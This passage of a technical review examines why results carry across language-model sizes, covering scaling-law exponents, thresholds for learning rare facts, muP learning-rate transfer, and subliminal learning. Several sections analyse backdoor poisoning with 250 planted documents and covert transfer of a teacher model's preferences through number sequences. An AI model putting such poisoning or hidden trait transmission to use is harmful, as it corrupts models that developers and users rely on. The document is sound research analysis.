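However, the two studies fit together only partly. In the German experiment, adding still more clean data weakened the effect again once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. This is normal in pretraining, but the regression leaves it out. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, almost entirely on two small language models. The number of poisoned examples needed also varied widely. Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour from about 500, but a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained with fewer clean examples, needed a few thousand.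 The two cases differ in model size, model family and data, so they don't show which of these was responsible.

### An exponent calculated from the text

The fourth kind of explanation concerns the exponent b in the scaling law's data penalty, B/D^b. Researchers normally fit b to finished training runs, but *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates it from two statistics of the training text.

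One is the conditional entropy H_n, the uncertainty that remains about the next token for someone who knows the n tokens before it. It equals the lowest average loss that any model can reach with that much context. Longer contexts reduce it, but by less and less, roughly as

H_n − H_∞ ≈ n^(−γ)

The other statistic is how strongly tokens n positions apart are correlated. For every pair of tokens, the researchers compare how often the two occur at that distance with how often they would by chance. They arrange the differences in a matrix and take its largest singular value, which measures the strength of the dominant pattern. This value falls with distance roughly as n^(−β).

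The derivation connects the two through the amount of text. In a sample of D tokens, random variation makes the measured frequencies uncertain by about 1/√D. A correlation weaker than this is lost in the noise, so a model can make use of tokens only up to the distance n\* at which n\*^(−β) equals D^(−1/2). It follows that

n\* ≈ D^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within this distance, its loss is close to the conditional entropy at n\*, and therefore

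L − H_∞ ≈ D^(−γ/(2β))

The exponent b is thus γ/(2β). The researchers measured both statistics in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last column of the table follows from the predicted exponent.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted b | Fall in L − H_∞ with ten times the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% |
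| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% |

They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The 95 per cent intervals for the measured exponent overlapped the predicted range for all 8 points used from WikiText, and for up to 10 of the first 12 from TinyStories. In a more detailed test, they examined the loss for each context length n separately. These curves differ widely, but they fell approximately onto a single curve when the researchers rescaled the amount of text by n^(2β) and the loss by n^(−γ). The match usually became visibly worse when β or γ moved outside its estimated range.

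The agreement is impressive because no constant in the prediction comes from fitting the curves of loss against the amount of text. However, the prediction and the measurements are not wholly separate, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. They did so because long contexts are too varied to count. Several architectures gave consistent values, as did a method that looks up word sequences in the text instead of training a network, which supports treating γ as a property of the text. The WikiText prediction is also loose, since its error range corresponds to a fall of between 23 and 32 per cent for ten times the text.

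Other theories trace the scaling law to language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a power law for the loss from word frequencies, by way of the growth of vocabulary and entropy. But the existence of a power law is weak evidence for any such theory, and predicting the exponent is a harder test. Cagnetta and colleagues note that other researchers have found power-law scaling even in models trained on random walks, which have no comparable structure.

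The formula omits parameter count partly because the derivation covers only models large enough that the amount of training text limits their performance. In a smaller model, the penalty A/N^a can hide the predicted curve. The derivation also assumes that models learn quickly within the usable distance. The transformers in the experiments did, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks not to. To show the predicted exponent, a small model therefore has to be deep enough, as well as large enough for its training text.

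The amount of text may change the exponent. The models in these experiments had only enough text to use a few tens of tokens of context, whereas the largest current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. In WikiText, correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the prediction uses only the rate at shorter distances. If the theory is right, b should change once a model has enough text to use correlations at longer distances.

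## When model size decides which rare data are learned

A fact that appears in ten documents is equally rare for every model trained on the same data, but a large model may learn it when a small one does not. In that case premise 2 holds but premise 3 fails, because learning to recall the fact from ten mentions takes spare capacity that only the larger model has.

Researchers observed this pattern before they could explain it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Accuracy depended strongly on that count for models of various sizes, including one with 176 billion parameters. Larger models did better on rare facts. But Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions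 that few pretraining documents support. Rarity thus helps explain the errors at every size, but the number of documents needed to learn a fact depends on the model.

### Thresholds in mixed training data

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied this limit with invented facts whose frequency they could set exactly. They generated short biographies of 320,000 made-up people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and trained models from scratch on the mixture. The mixing ratio r is the share of training tokens from the biographies. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence about a person and counted its answer as correct only if it matched exactly. Random guessing would score 0.44 per cent.

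With r fixed, they trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then rose quickly to more than 60 per cent. The critical size was smaller when r was larger.

The mixing ratio had a similar threshold. The table gives results for a model with 70 million parameters, averaged over three runs with similar results. The number of appearances follows from the size of the dataset.

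| Mixing ratio r | Appearances of each biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 100 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | about 200 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | about 250 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | about 300 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | about 350 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | about 400 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | about 450 | 58.1% |

To test whether models at low ratios only needed more training, Gu and colleagues extended the run at r = 0.2 to 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times. Accuracy remained near zero, even though 400 appearances were enough for 40 per cent accuracy at r = 0.4. The number of appearances therefore can't be what decides the outcome here. As r fell, the training time needed to reach 40 per cent accuracy first grew in proportion to 1/r and then much faster. At r = 0.25 it was more than twice what an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios predicted.

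The small model had enough capacity to store all the biographies. The five attributes take about 46 bits per person, or 15 million bits for all 320,000 people. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that trained models store about 2 bits per parameter, at which rate this model would store about 140 million bits. When biographies made up 80 per cent of the text, a model of the same size learned most of them, with 87 per cent accuracy.

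The thresholds don't seem to come from the scoring or the training settings. They also appeared in the loss, which isn't scored all-or-nothing, and the trends were similar with other batch sizes, learning rates and schedules. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also had a threshold in r, although Gu and colleagues trained these only briefly and on far fewer biographies.

### The knapsack account

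Gu and colleagues compare a model to someone filling a knapsack with a weight limit. The best strategy is to pack the items with the most value per kilogram. In a language model, value per kilogram corresponds to the reduction in loss per bit of capacity.

Storing one bit of a fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up, so the value of that bit is the fact's frequency. If each fact has frequency p within the biographies, its frequency in the whole text is rp. For a model that trains only on biographies, every fact has the same value and the loss falls steadily with capacity:

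L = C + p · max(H − M, 0)

Here M is the model's capacity in bits, H is the total number of bits in all the facts, and C is the loss that remains once the model has stored everything. There is no threshold in this case.

Web text is different because it has diminishing returns. The model can store common words and grammar cheaply, and each further regularity helps less. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as A/M^α, one more bit is worth (1 − r) · αA/M^(α+1). A small model has so many valuable regularities left to learn that all of its capacity goes to the web text. The biographies become worth storing only when

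rp > (1 − r) · αA/M^(α+1)

Beyond this point, every additional bit of capacity goes to the biographies until the model has stored them all. A modest increase in size can therefore take a model from storing almost none of them to storing most.

For small r, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies of widely varying frequency, which together made up 1 per cent of the text. They estimated α as 0.283 from the loss on web text, which gave a predicted exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152. Under these two exponents, a model with ten times the parameters could learn facts 14 to 19 times rarer.

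The account also predicts that removing some of the biographies can help, because each remaining one then appears more often. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies at r = 0.2 did no better than chance. When trained on a random 800,000 of them at the same ratio, it scored 1.2 per cent, and with 720,000 it scored 39.8 per cent. Going from 800,000 to 720,000 makes each remaining biography only 11 per cent more frequent. Few other explanations would predict such a jump, so this is the best evidence for the account.

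The theory describes a model that has trained long enough and uses its capacity as well as possible, which real training only approximates. The invented facts are also unusually uniform. Real facts differ in how often they occur and how hard they are to learn, so each has its own threshold, and accuracy averaged over many of them can rise smoothly. This may be why Kandpal and colleagues found a gradual relationship rather than a sudden jump.

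For released models, Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often facts occur in training text. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models reached 60 per cent accuracy on less popular facts, and the popularity needed for that accuracy fell roughly as a power of model size. The trend is loose, and when they used it to estimate GPT-4's size from which facts it answered correctly, the 95 per cent interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

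A small model's failure to learn something rare is therefore poor evidence about a larger model. This also matters for teams that use small models to choose training data. Success is more likely to transfer. If both models train on the same text, a fact that is frequent enough for the small model to learn should be frequent enough for the large one. If the text grows in proportion to model size N while the number of mentions stays fixed, the fact's frequency falls as 1/N, and the threshold for learning it falls slightly faster, as N^(−1.15) or N^(−1.28). The larger model should still learn the fact, provided that these exponents hold beyond the tested sizes. If the text grows much faster than the model, the fact can drop below the threshold.

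### Features in order of utility

Under the scaling law, more text can't always make up for a smaller model, because it leaves the parameter penalty unchanged. If both exponents are 0.3, a compute-optimal model ten times larger reaches a loss that the smaller model can only approach, however long it trains.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a similar argument and ask which part of the data the smaller model fails to learn. They analyse a simple network that learns many regression tasks at once, each predicting some numbers from an input. A task has several features, which are directions in the input that matter for its answer. A feature's strength is how much the task's error falls when the network represents that feature. All the tasks share a layer of width N, which can represent only N features.

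Huang and colleagues proved that the best such network keeps the N features with the highest utility, where the utility of feature j of task k is

u(k, j) = π(k) · λ(k, j)

with π the frequency of the task and λ the strength of the feature.

Suppose a common task makes up 99 per cent of the data and its jth feature has a strength of 1/j². A rare task makes up the other 1 per cent and has a single feature of strength 1, so that feature's utility is 0.01. The ninth feature of the common task has a utility of 0.99/81, or about 0.012, and the tenth has 0.99/100, or 0.0099. The rare feature therefore ranks tenth, and the network needs a width of 10 to keep it. If the rare task makes up only 0.25 per cent of the data, its feature's utility is 0.0025. Nineteen features of the common task then rank above it, so the network needs a width of 20.

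With these strengths, a task that is four times rarer needs twice the width. A stronger feature makes up for rarity. For example, a feature of strength 4 at a frequency of 0.25 per cent again has a utility of 0.01 and needs a width of only 10. A network of width 9 could represent the rare feature, but it would have to give up a more useful one.

Huang and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 32 such tasks for 100,000 steps, and the losses closely matched this ranking. Extending training to a million steps did not help the narrower networks learn the tasks they had missed.

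### The update-and-forget cycle

Huang and colleagues also explain how gradient descent reaches the end state that the ranking describes. When a narrow network trains on a rare example, its weights move a little towards the rare feature. The common examples that follow move the same weights back.

In the simplest case, a single neuron can align with either a common task or a rare one. If G updates on the common task follow an update on the rare one, a small alignment with the rare task shrinks by a factor of about

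e^(−2ηG)

where η is the learning rate. With η at 0.001, 64 common updates leave 88 per cent of the alignment, but 1,280 leave only 8 per cent. If the next rare example comes that late, the network has to start almost from scratch.

In a wide network, this pull weakens during training, because the common tasks move the weights only to the extent that the network hasn't yet learned them. Huang and colleagues proved that the combined gradient of the common tasks is at most 2√(μδ), where μ is the largest utility among the common features and δ is the frequency-weighted error that remains on the common tasks. Once a wide network has learned the common features, δ is small, so the common tasks undo little of what the network learns from a rare example.

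To test this, they withheld a rare task for a fixed number of steps and then presented many examples of it in a single batch. They varied the length of the gap from run to run but kept the task's overall frequency the same. With long gaps, narrow networks learned the rare feature from each such batch and lost nearly all of it before the next one, while wide networks kept enough to build on.

They then looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained models of the OLMo design, with about 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted short sequences from two artificial tasks into this text. In the first task, they gave 100 unrelated tokens a secret ranking. Each sequence contained two of these tokens followed by a label indicating whether the first ranked below the second. They trained on only half of the 10,000 possible pairs and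 tested on the rest, so a model could not succeed by memorising pairs. The second task was addition modulo 100 with a similarly hidden code. The most frequent version of a task appeared about 1,000 times per batch, and the rarest about once every ten batches.

Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. When the task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve of task loss against general language-modelling loss. When it appeared once per batch, the smaller models followed the curve at first and then levelled off one after another. Premise 3 thus held only for the more frequent version of the task.

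The gradients also fit the explanation. In the neurons that mattered most for the ranking task, Huang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve performance on the task. A value of zero means that ordinary text does not disturb the task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was close to zero and varied by about 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 and varied by about 0.09, so ordinary text kept pushing the weights back and forth along that direction.

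However, the runs used the same learning rate for every model size, so the small models may have done worse partly because that rate suited them less well. Huang and colleagues tested only two inserted tasks and no model above 4 billion parameters. They regard their explanation as incomplete, since larger models may also learn from fewer examples or represent things that smaller ones cannot.

### Why 250 poisoned documents were enough

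These thresholds seem hard to reconcile with the poisoning result. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents planted a backdoor in every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 3,000 appearances of each biography.

A plausible explanation is that learning something rare has two requirements. It must be frequent and useful enough for the model to devote capacity to it, and the model must then see it a certain number of times. Model size affects the first requirement much more than the second. If the backdoor easily meets the first in every model tested, only the number of examples matters, and that number can be about the same at every size. The biographies did not meet the first requirement, so seeing them more often helped little. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, none of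 which tested it directly.

The frequencies are consistent with this explanation. At r = 0.2, biographies of 320,000 people made up a fifth of the text, so each biography appeared only once in about 160 million tokens. The 70-million-parameter model began to learn them at r = 0.3, when each appeared about once in 107 million tokens. If the threshold falls with size as Gu and colleagues measured, a model with 600 million parameters would begin to learn biographies that each appeared once in about 1.3 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters would begin at once in about 44 billion. The poisoned documents appeared about once in 48 million tokens for the smaller model and once in a billion for the larger. By this estimate, they were about 26 times as frequent as necessary in the smaller model and 42 times in the larger. These factors are very rough, because the two teams used different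 text and the calculation extrapolates well beyond the model sizes at which Gu and colleagues measured biography thresholds.

The backdoor is also more useful to learn than a biography. It consists of one rule, that gibberish follows the trigger, and each poisoned document contains 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. Learning someone's birth city, one of 200 possibilities, lowers the loss by at most 7.6 bits each time the city appears. In the ranking task, knowing the order of the tokens lowers it by at most one bit per example. The smaller OLMo models levelled off on that task even though it appeared about once every 4 million tokens, more than ten times as often as the poisoned documents in the 600-million-parameter model's training data. The backdoor's advantage is probably smaller than the length of the gibberish suggests, because after a few random tokens a model will predict more of them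 even without the backdoor.

Gu and colleagues give another example of a rule that a small model can learn from few examples. They trained a 70-million-parameter model to find the largest of 30 numbers by comparing them one at a time. It reached 60 per cent accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples, which made up less than 0.01 per cent of the training text. But this task also had thresholds in model size and mixing ratio, so a rule's simplicity lowers the thresholds without removing them.

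Anthropic, which took part in the poisoning study, limits the result in its summary to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A more complicated backdoor might have a threshold that small models don't meet, in which case the number of documents needed would depend on model size.

The poisoning experiments can't show whether the backdoor has a threshold. When Souly and colleagues doubled the clean text for a given model, the poisoned documents became half as frequent, but 250 were still enough. This result would be expected whether the backdoor was far above its threshold or had none. Souly and colleagues' smallest model was also larger than those in which Gu and colleagues saw the clearest thresholds.

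An experiment could settle this by varying how frequently an item appears separately from its total number of appearances. Researchers would insert either the gibberish backdoor or a single invented biography into web text, about once every 50 million, 500 million or 5 billion tokens. They would train models with 70 million and 600 million parameters until each item had appeared at least 250 times, with a complete run for each amount of text. The longest run for the smaller model would take 1.25 trillion tokens and about 5 × 10^20 operations, a small fraction of the compute used to train Souly and colleagues' largest models.

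If the explanation is right, there will be a frequency below which extra appearances hardly help. That frequency will be lower for the backdoor than for the biography, and lower for the larger model than for the smaller one. Above it, both models will need about the same number of appearances. If 250 appearances plant the backdoor in the 70-million-parameter model at every spacing, the threshold doesn't affect learning in this range. If the biography is as easy to learn as the backdoor at the same spacing, frequency alone explains the contrast between the two studies, and the gain from each appearance doesn't matter.

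## Explanations that rest on properties of gradient-based training

In Huang and colleagues' account, a network's width determines which rare features it keeps. Width also matters in other explanations of gradient descent, but theory sometimes shows how to cancel its effect, so that a number measured in a narrow network applies to a wide one. The best-known example is the learning rate. A simple argument shows how much lower it has to be in a wider network.

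### Why the learning rate should fall with width

Take a single number y in the output of a hidden layer. It is a sum of n products,

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where n is the width, the x's are the layer's inputs and the w's are its weights. Suppose the inputs are typically about 1 in size. Training usually starts from random weights of typical size 1/√n. The products then have random signs and partly cancel, and n such terms add up to about √n × 1/√n = 1. So y starts out at about the same size in a network of any width.

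Now let the network take one training step on a single token. The gradient for weight wⱼ is g·xⱼ, where g is how strongly the loss responds to y. Adam, the optimizer that AdamW builds on, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, whether its gradient is large or small. The change in y is therefore about

Δy ≈ −η · sign(g) · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

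The direction in which each weight moves depends on the sign of its input, so all the terms in the change to y have the same sign. The change is about ηn. With a learning rate of 0.001, y changes by about 0.26 in a network of width 256 and by about 4.1 in one of width 4,096, which is several times the size of y. To keep the change constant, the learning rate has to fall as 1/n. The wider network needs a sixteenth of the narrower one's learning rate, and y then changes by 0.26 in both.

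Maximal update parametrization, or muP, applies this rule to whole networks. A researcher finds the best learning rate in a narrow network and divides it by m for the hidden layers of a network m times as wide. The explanation still depends on width, so premise 2 is false for the raw learning rate. If the rule is right, premise 2 is true for the base learning rate, which is the value before the division.

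muP comes from the study of infinitely wide networks, which are easier to analyse because only the overall behaviour of each layer matters. Simon and colleagues describe two ways of taking this limit. If the final layer's weights shrink as 1/√width, the hidden layers hardly change during training, and the network behaves much like a linear model whose features are fixed from the start. If those weights shrink as 1/width, the hidden layers have to change more to compensate, and the network learns features at any width. muP follows the second route.

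The limit makes the explanation independent of width, but not of depth. Theorists keep very deep networks stable by scaling down each layer's contribution, either by 1/depth or by 1/√depth. Simon and colleagues report that transformers trained with the two scalings reach qualitatively different solutions, and that it isn't clear which limit matters more. A learning rate that carries over between widths may therefore need another correction when the larger model is also deeper.

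### How closely networks of different widths agree

If real networks behave like infinitely wide ones, real networks of different widths should behave like each other. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers and transformers of many widths under muP, mostly without repeating data. They compared the networks' losses, as well as their outputs on individual test items.

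Early in training, sufficiently wide networks agreed on both, though the width required depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million small images, a width of 128 was enough for one full pass through the data. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, networks came close to agreeing at widths near 512. Transformers trained on the Wikipedia text of Wikitext-103 needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass.

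On the harder tasks, the narrower networks fell behind as training continued, starting with the narrowest. So the width needed for agreement increases with training time. Wikitext-103 contains only about 100 million tokens, so a width of 4,000 may not be enough for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

Part of the gap between narrow and wide networks is random. Each network's output depends somewhat on its initial weights, and this variation shrinks as width grows. Averaging the outputs of several networks removes the variation, but Vyas and colleagues found that the average of many narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one. Averaging a small experiment over different random seeds therefore reduces the noise but leaves the systematic effect of narrowness.

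They also compared a regularity called the edge of stability. Suppose that along one direction in weight space the loss is ½λd², where d is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent changes the distance to

(1 − ηλ) · d

If the curvature λ is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. At a learning rate of 0.01, this threshold is 200. The sharpness is the curvature along the steepest direction. When gradient descent uses all the data at every step, the sharpness often rises to about 2/η and hovers there while the loss keeps falling over time, a behavior called the edge of stability.

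The threshold depends on the learning rate but not on the width. Vyas and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-5m with small batches, where the sharpness can settle at a different level. They found that the sharpness rose to a final value and fluctuated around it in much the same way at different widths. This is good evidence of consistency across widths for that task and for networks trained under muP. They did not find the same consistency under a parametrization from the limit without feature learning.

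Vyas and colleagues suggested that the wide limit might also help explain in-context learning and induction heads. Later work on language models gives the theory more limited support. The finding that the critical batch size hardly grows with model size fits the theory. But transformers can also grow in the number and size of their attention heads and the length of their context, and Simon and colleagues note that each of these has its own limit. The amount of text in each batch also undermines the calculation behind muP.

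### When the learning rate transfers for another reason

Many developers of open language models have used muP or a variant of it. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) examined why muP works and found that the assumption behind its scaling rule holds only briefly at the start of training.

They consider how much a layer's output Y changes relative to its size, and split this into two factors:

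‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (a_Δ/a_W) · ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

Here W is the layer's weight matrix, ΔW is the change from one update, and the double bars denote overall size. The number a_W measures how well the weights line up with the inputs, and a_Δ measures the same for the update. Both lie between 0 and 1.

Random weights line up with the inputs only by chance, so a_W starts at about 1/√n. Under muP's assumption that the update lines up equally well at every width, the ratio a_Δ/a_W grows as √n. The relative weight change then has to shrink as 1/√n to compensate. With Adam and the usual initial weights, this is equivalent to lowering the learning rate as 1/n.

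Kosson and colleagues measured the ratio while training LLaMA-style transformers. It started at different values for different widths, as muP assumes, but soon fell to about 1 at every width. After that, equal relative weight changes produce equal relative output changes across widths, so shrinking the relative weight changes in a wider network makes it learn too slowly.

One cause is batch size. The earlier calculation used a single token, whose own contribution to the update lines up perfectly with its input. In a batch of B tokens, the others also contribute. If their gradients are unrelated, each lines up with that input only about 1/√n as well, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, but together they amount to about √(B/n) times the token's own contribution. The batches in these experiments held about a million tokens, and the layers had at most 6,144 inputs, so the others' combined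 contribution would be at least 13 times the token's own. Early in training, the gradients of different tokens are similar, so the update still lines up well with the inputs. As the gradients become less similar, the alignment starts to depend on width. This problem does not arise in theoretical analyses that let the width go to infinity with a fixed batch size.

The learning rate nevertheless transferred in practice, and weight decay explains why. In the common version of AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is now the weight decay setting. This reduces the squared size of the weights by about 2ηλ‖W‖². If the update is roughly perpendicular to the weights, it adds ‖ΔW‖². The two balance when

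‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ ≈ √(2ηλ)

so after a while the relative weight change depends only on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay.

Suppose a researcher makes the network 16 times wider and divides η by 16, as muP requires. If λ stays the same, as in standard weight decay, the relative weight change eventually becomes a quarter of what it was in the narrower network, as muP prescribes. If λ is multiplied by 16, ηλ stays the same and so does the relative weight change. This second method, called independent weight decay, cancels muP's scaling after the early part of training. Yet Kosson and colleagues found good transfer with independent weight decay and poor transfer with the standard kind, in tests on models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. Several other groups, including Bergsma and colleagues, had already found that muP needed independent weight decay,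 without noticing that it contradicts muP's rule.

muP's remaining effect is to make updates smaller early in training. In the example, the wide network's first updates are a sixteenth of what they would be without muP, and they approach full size as the weights settle. Developers often create a similar effect with warmup, which gradually raises the learning rate at the start of a run. Kosson and colleagues therefore removed muP's scaling and tried different warmups. Ordinary linear warmup did not restore good transfer, even when it lasted half the run. An additional warmup that started at 1/m and rose exponentially could restore it, though it sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates.

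### What this does to premise 1

The finding here is that the best base learning rate is about the same at every width. The stated mechanism was that muP's scaling keeps changes in each layer's output constant across widths. It doesn't do so for most of training, so premise 1 was false, but the finding still held in wider networks.

A researcher who trusted the accepted but mistaken explanation would have had no reason to prefer independent weight decay, and might have chosen the standard kind because it preserves muP's scaling throughout training. The learning rate would then have transferred poorly. Transfer depended on a condition that the explanation left out, and repeated success had not revealed it because successful users happened to meet it.

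Kosson and colleagues keep muP's aim, which is to make a given base learning rate produce the same relative changes in a layer's output at every width. They reject only its rule for achieving this after the start of training. A researcher who had claimed only the aim would have been right, but setting a learning rate also requires knowing how the alignment behaves. The narrowest layers Kosson and colleagues measured had 128 inputs, so researchers with little compute could have detected the rule's failure.

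Wang and Aitchison, who had earlier studied why muP needs independent weight decay, offer a rival explanation. They argue that AdamW's average over recent updates should cover a similar stretch of training in networks of every size, which also requires a constant ηλ. Kosson and colleagues object that each update depends on the ones before it, so the final weights aren't simply an average of independent contributions.

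Good transfer across widths can't distinguish between these two accounts, because both imply the same settings, but they might differ for longer runs. If the average should cover a fixed fraction of training, ηλ has to fall as the number of steps grows. Kosson and colleagues' argument about width gives no reason for such a change. A researcher whose larger model will also train on more text therefore needs to know which account is right.

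Kosson and colleagues studied only AdamW. They expect similar changes in alignment with plain gradient descent, but not necessarily with newer optimizers such as Muon, which adjust each weight matrix as a whole. In image classifiers trained on ImageNet, independent weight decay again gave much better transfer than standard weight decay, but the additional warmup was unnecessary. They still regard muP with independent weight decay as a sound practical method.

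### A theorem without a parameter count

The theory of subliminal learning does not involve parameter count. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to the trait. They also proved a theorem about two networks that start with identical weights. Suppose one network, the teacher, takes a small step of gradient descent on some task, and the other, the student, then takes a small step towards reproducing the teacher's outputs on any inputs. To first order, the student's step can't make it worse at the teacher's task, and will usually make it better.

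The proof is short for a network with one output f. Let Δ_T be the teacher's change in weights, and let J be the gradient of f with respect to the weights, for the input on which the student trains. The teacher's output on that input changes by about J·Δ_T. If the student minimises half the squared difference between its own output and the teacher's, its change in weights is

Δ_S = η · (J·Δ_T) · J

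The product of the two changes is then

Δ_S·Δ_T = η · (J·Δ_T)²

which can't be negative. The teacher moved in the direction that lowers its loss fastest, so any step with a positive product also lowers that loss, provided it is small enough. If the network has several outputs, the square becomes a sum of squares.

Suppose a network has two weights, the teacher's step is (0.2, −0.1), and J is (1, 1). The teacher's output rises by 0.1, so with η = 1 the student moves by (0.1, 0.1). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two steps is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, so the student still moves partly in the teacher's direction.

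The proof holds for any number of weights, but it determines only the sign of the product, which may be extremely small. It also covers only a single step and requires both networks to start with the same weights. If they start with different weights, the student's error includes all the differences between the networks, and their gradients no longer match. The product then no longer reduces to a square, so it can have either sign.

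### The image classifier

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the effect lasts beyond one step, using an experiment that Cloud and colleagues designed. The network has about 270,000 parameters and classifies handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on the digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

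The student saw no digits or labels during training, yet it classified 55 per cent of test digits correctly on average over 100 repetitions, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Its gradient was almost perpendicular to the one that would improve its digit classification, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the two were positively aligned on 78 per cent of steps, and the small gains accumulated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each update, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the alignment in the theorem also causes the effect over many steps, at least in this network.

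*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, in which accuracy was 75 per cent when teacher and student started from the same weights and 9.5 per cent when they did not. Accuracy also rose steeply as the number of extra outputs increased from one, and levelled off between five and ten. When there are few outputs, they carry little information about how the teacher changed. The direction of the effect thus follows from the theorem, but its size depends on the design of the network.

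### Language models

In the language-model version, a teacher with a preference, such as for cats, writes sequences of numbers. Researchers discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune the student on the rest. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1 per cent of answers, and the student did so in 91.1 per cent. For a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, the figure was 2.9 per cent.

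The theorem doesn't quite cover this experiment, because in many such studies the teacher has the same weights as the student and gets its preference from an instruction in its prompt, so it has taken no gradient step. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that fits this case better in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction acts much like a steering vector added to the teacher's activations, and that fine-tuning on the numbers gives the student a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. When adding an animal's vector directly could not change the model's stated preference, the numbers did not transmit a preference for that animal either.

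The effect can be fragile. Researchers often fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small addition to each. A number called the rank sets the complexity of these additions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. At one rank, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 per cent without a system prompt. The figure before training was 9 per cent. The team saw no transmission in Llama 3.1.

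Two later studies dispute the conclusion about LoRA. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, 2026) obtained the effect at every rank and when training all the weights, after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also obtained it when training all the weights, using plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought could not produce it. The earlier failures therefore seem to reflect particular training settings. These results don't remove the separate limitation that the effect depends on the prompt.

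### Is a shared starting point necessary?

The theorem shows that, under its other assumptions, a shared starting point is sufficient. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is also necessary, because only networks that started alike will connect the same quirks in the numbers with the same preference. Li and colleagues' classifier supports this view, since it learned nothing from a teacher with different initial weights.

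Tang and colleagues tested the claim on small language models that had only been pretrained. They used Pythia models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and OLMo models with about 1 billion. For each kind of pair, they trained many students under different settings and counted those whose preference for the target animal exceeded every control student's. The table gives the share of such students and their median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

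| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 points |
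| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

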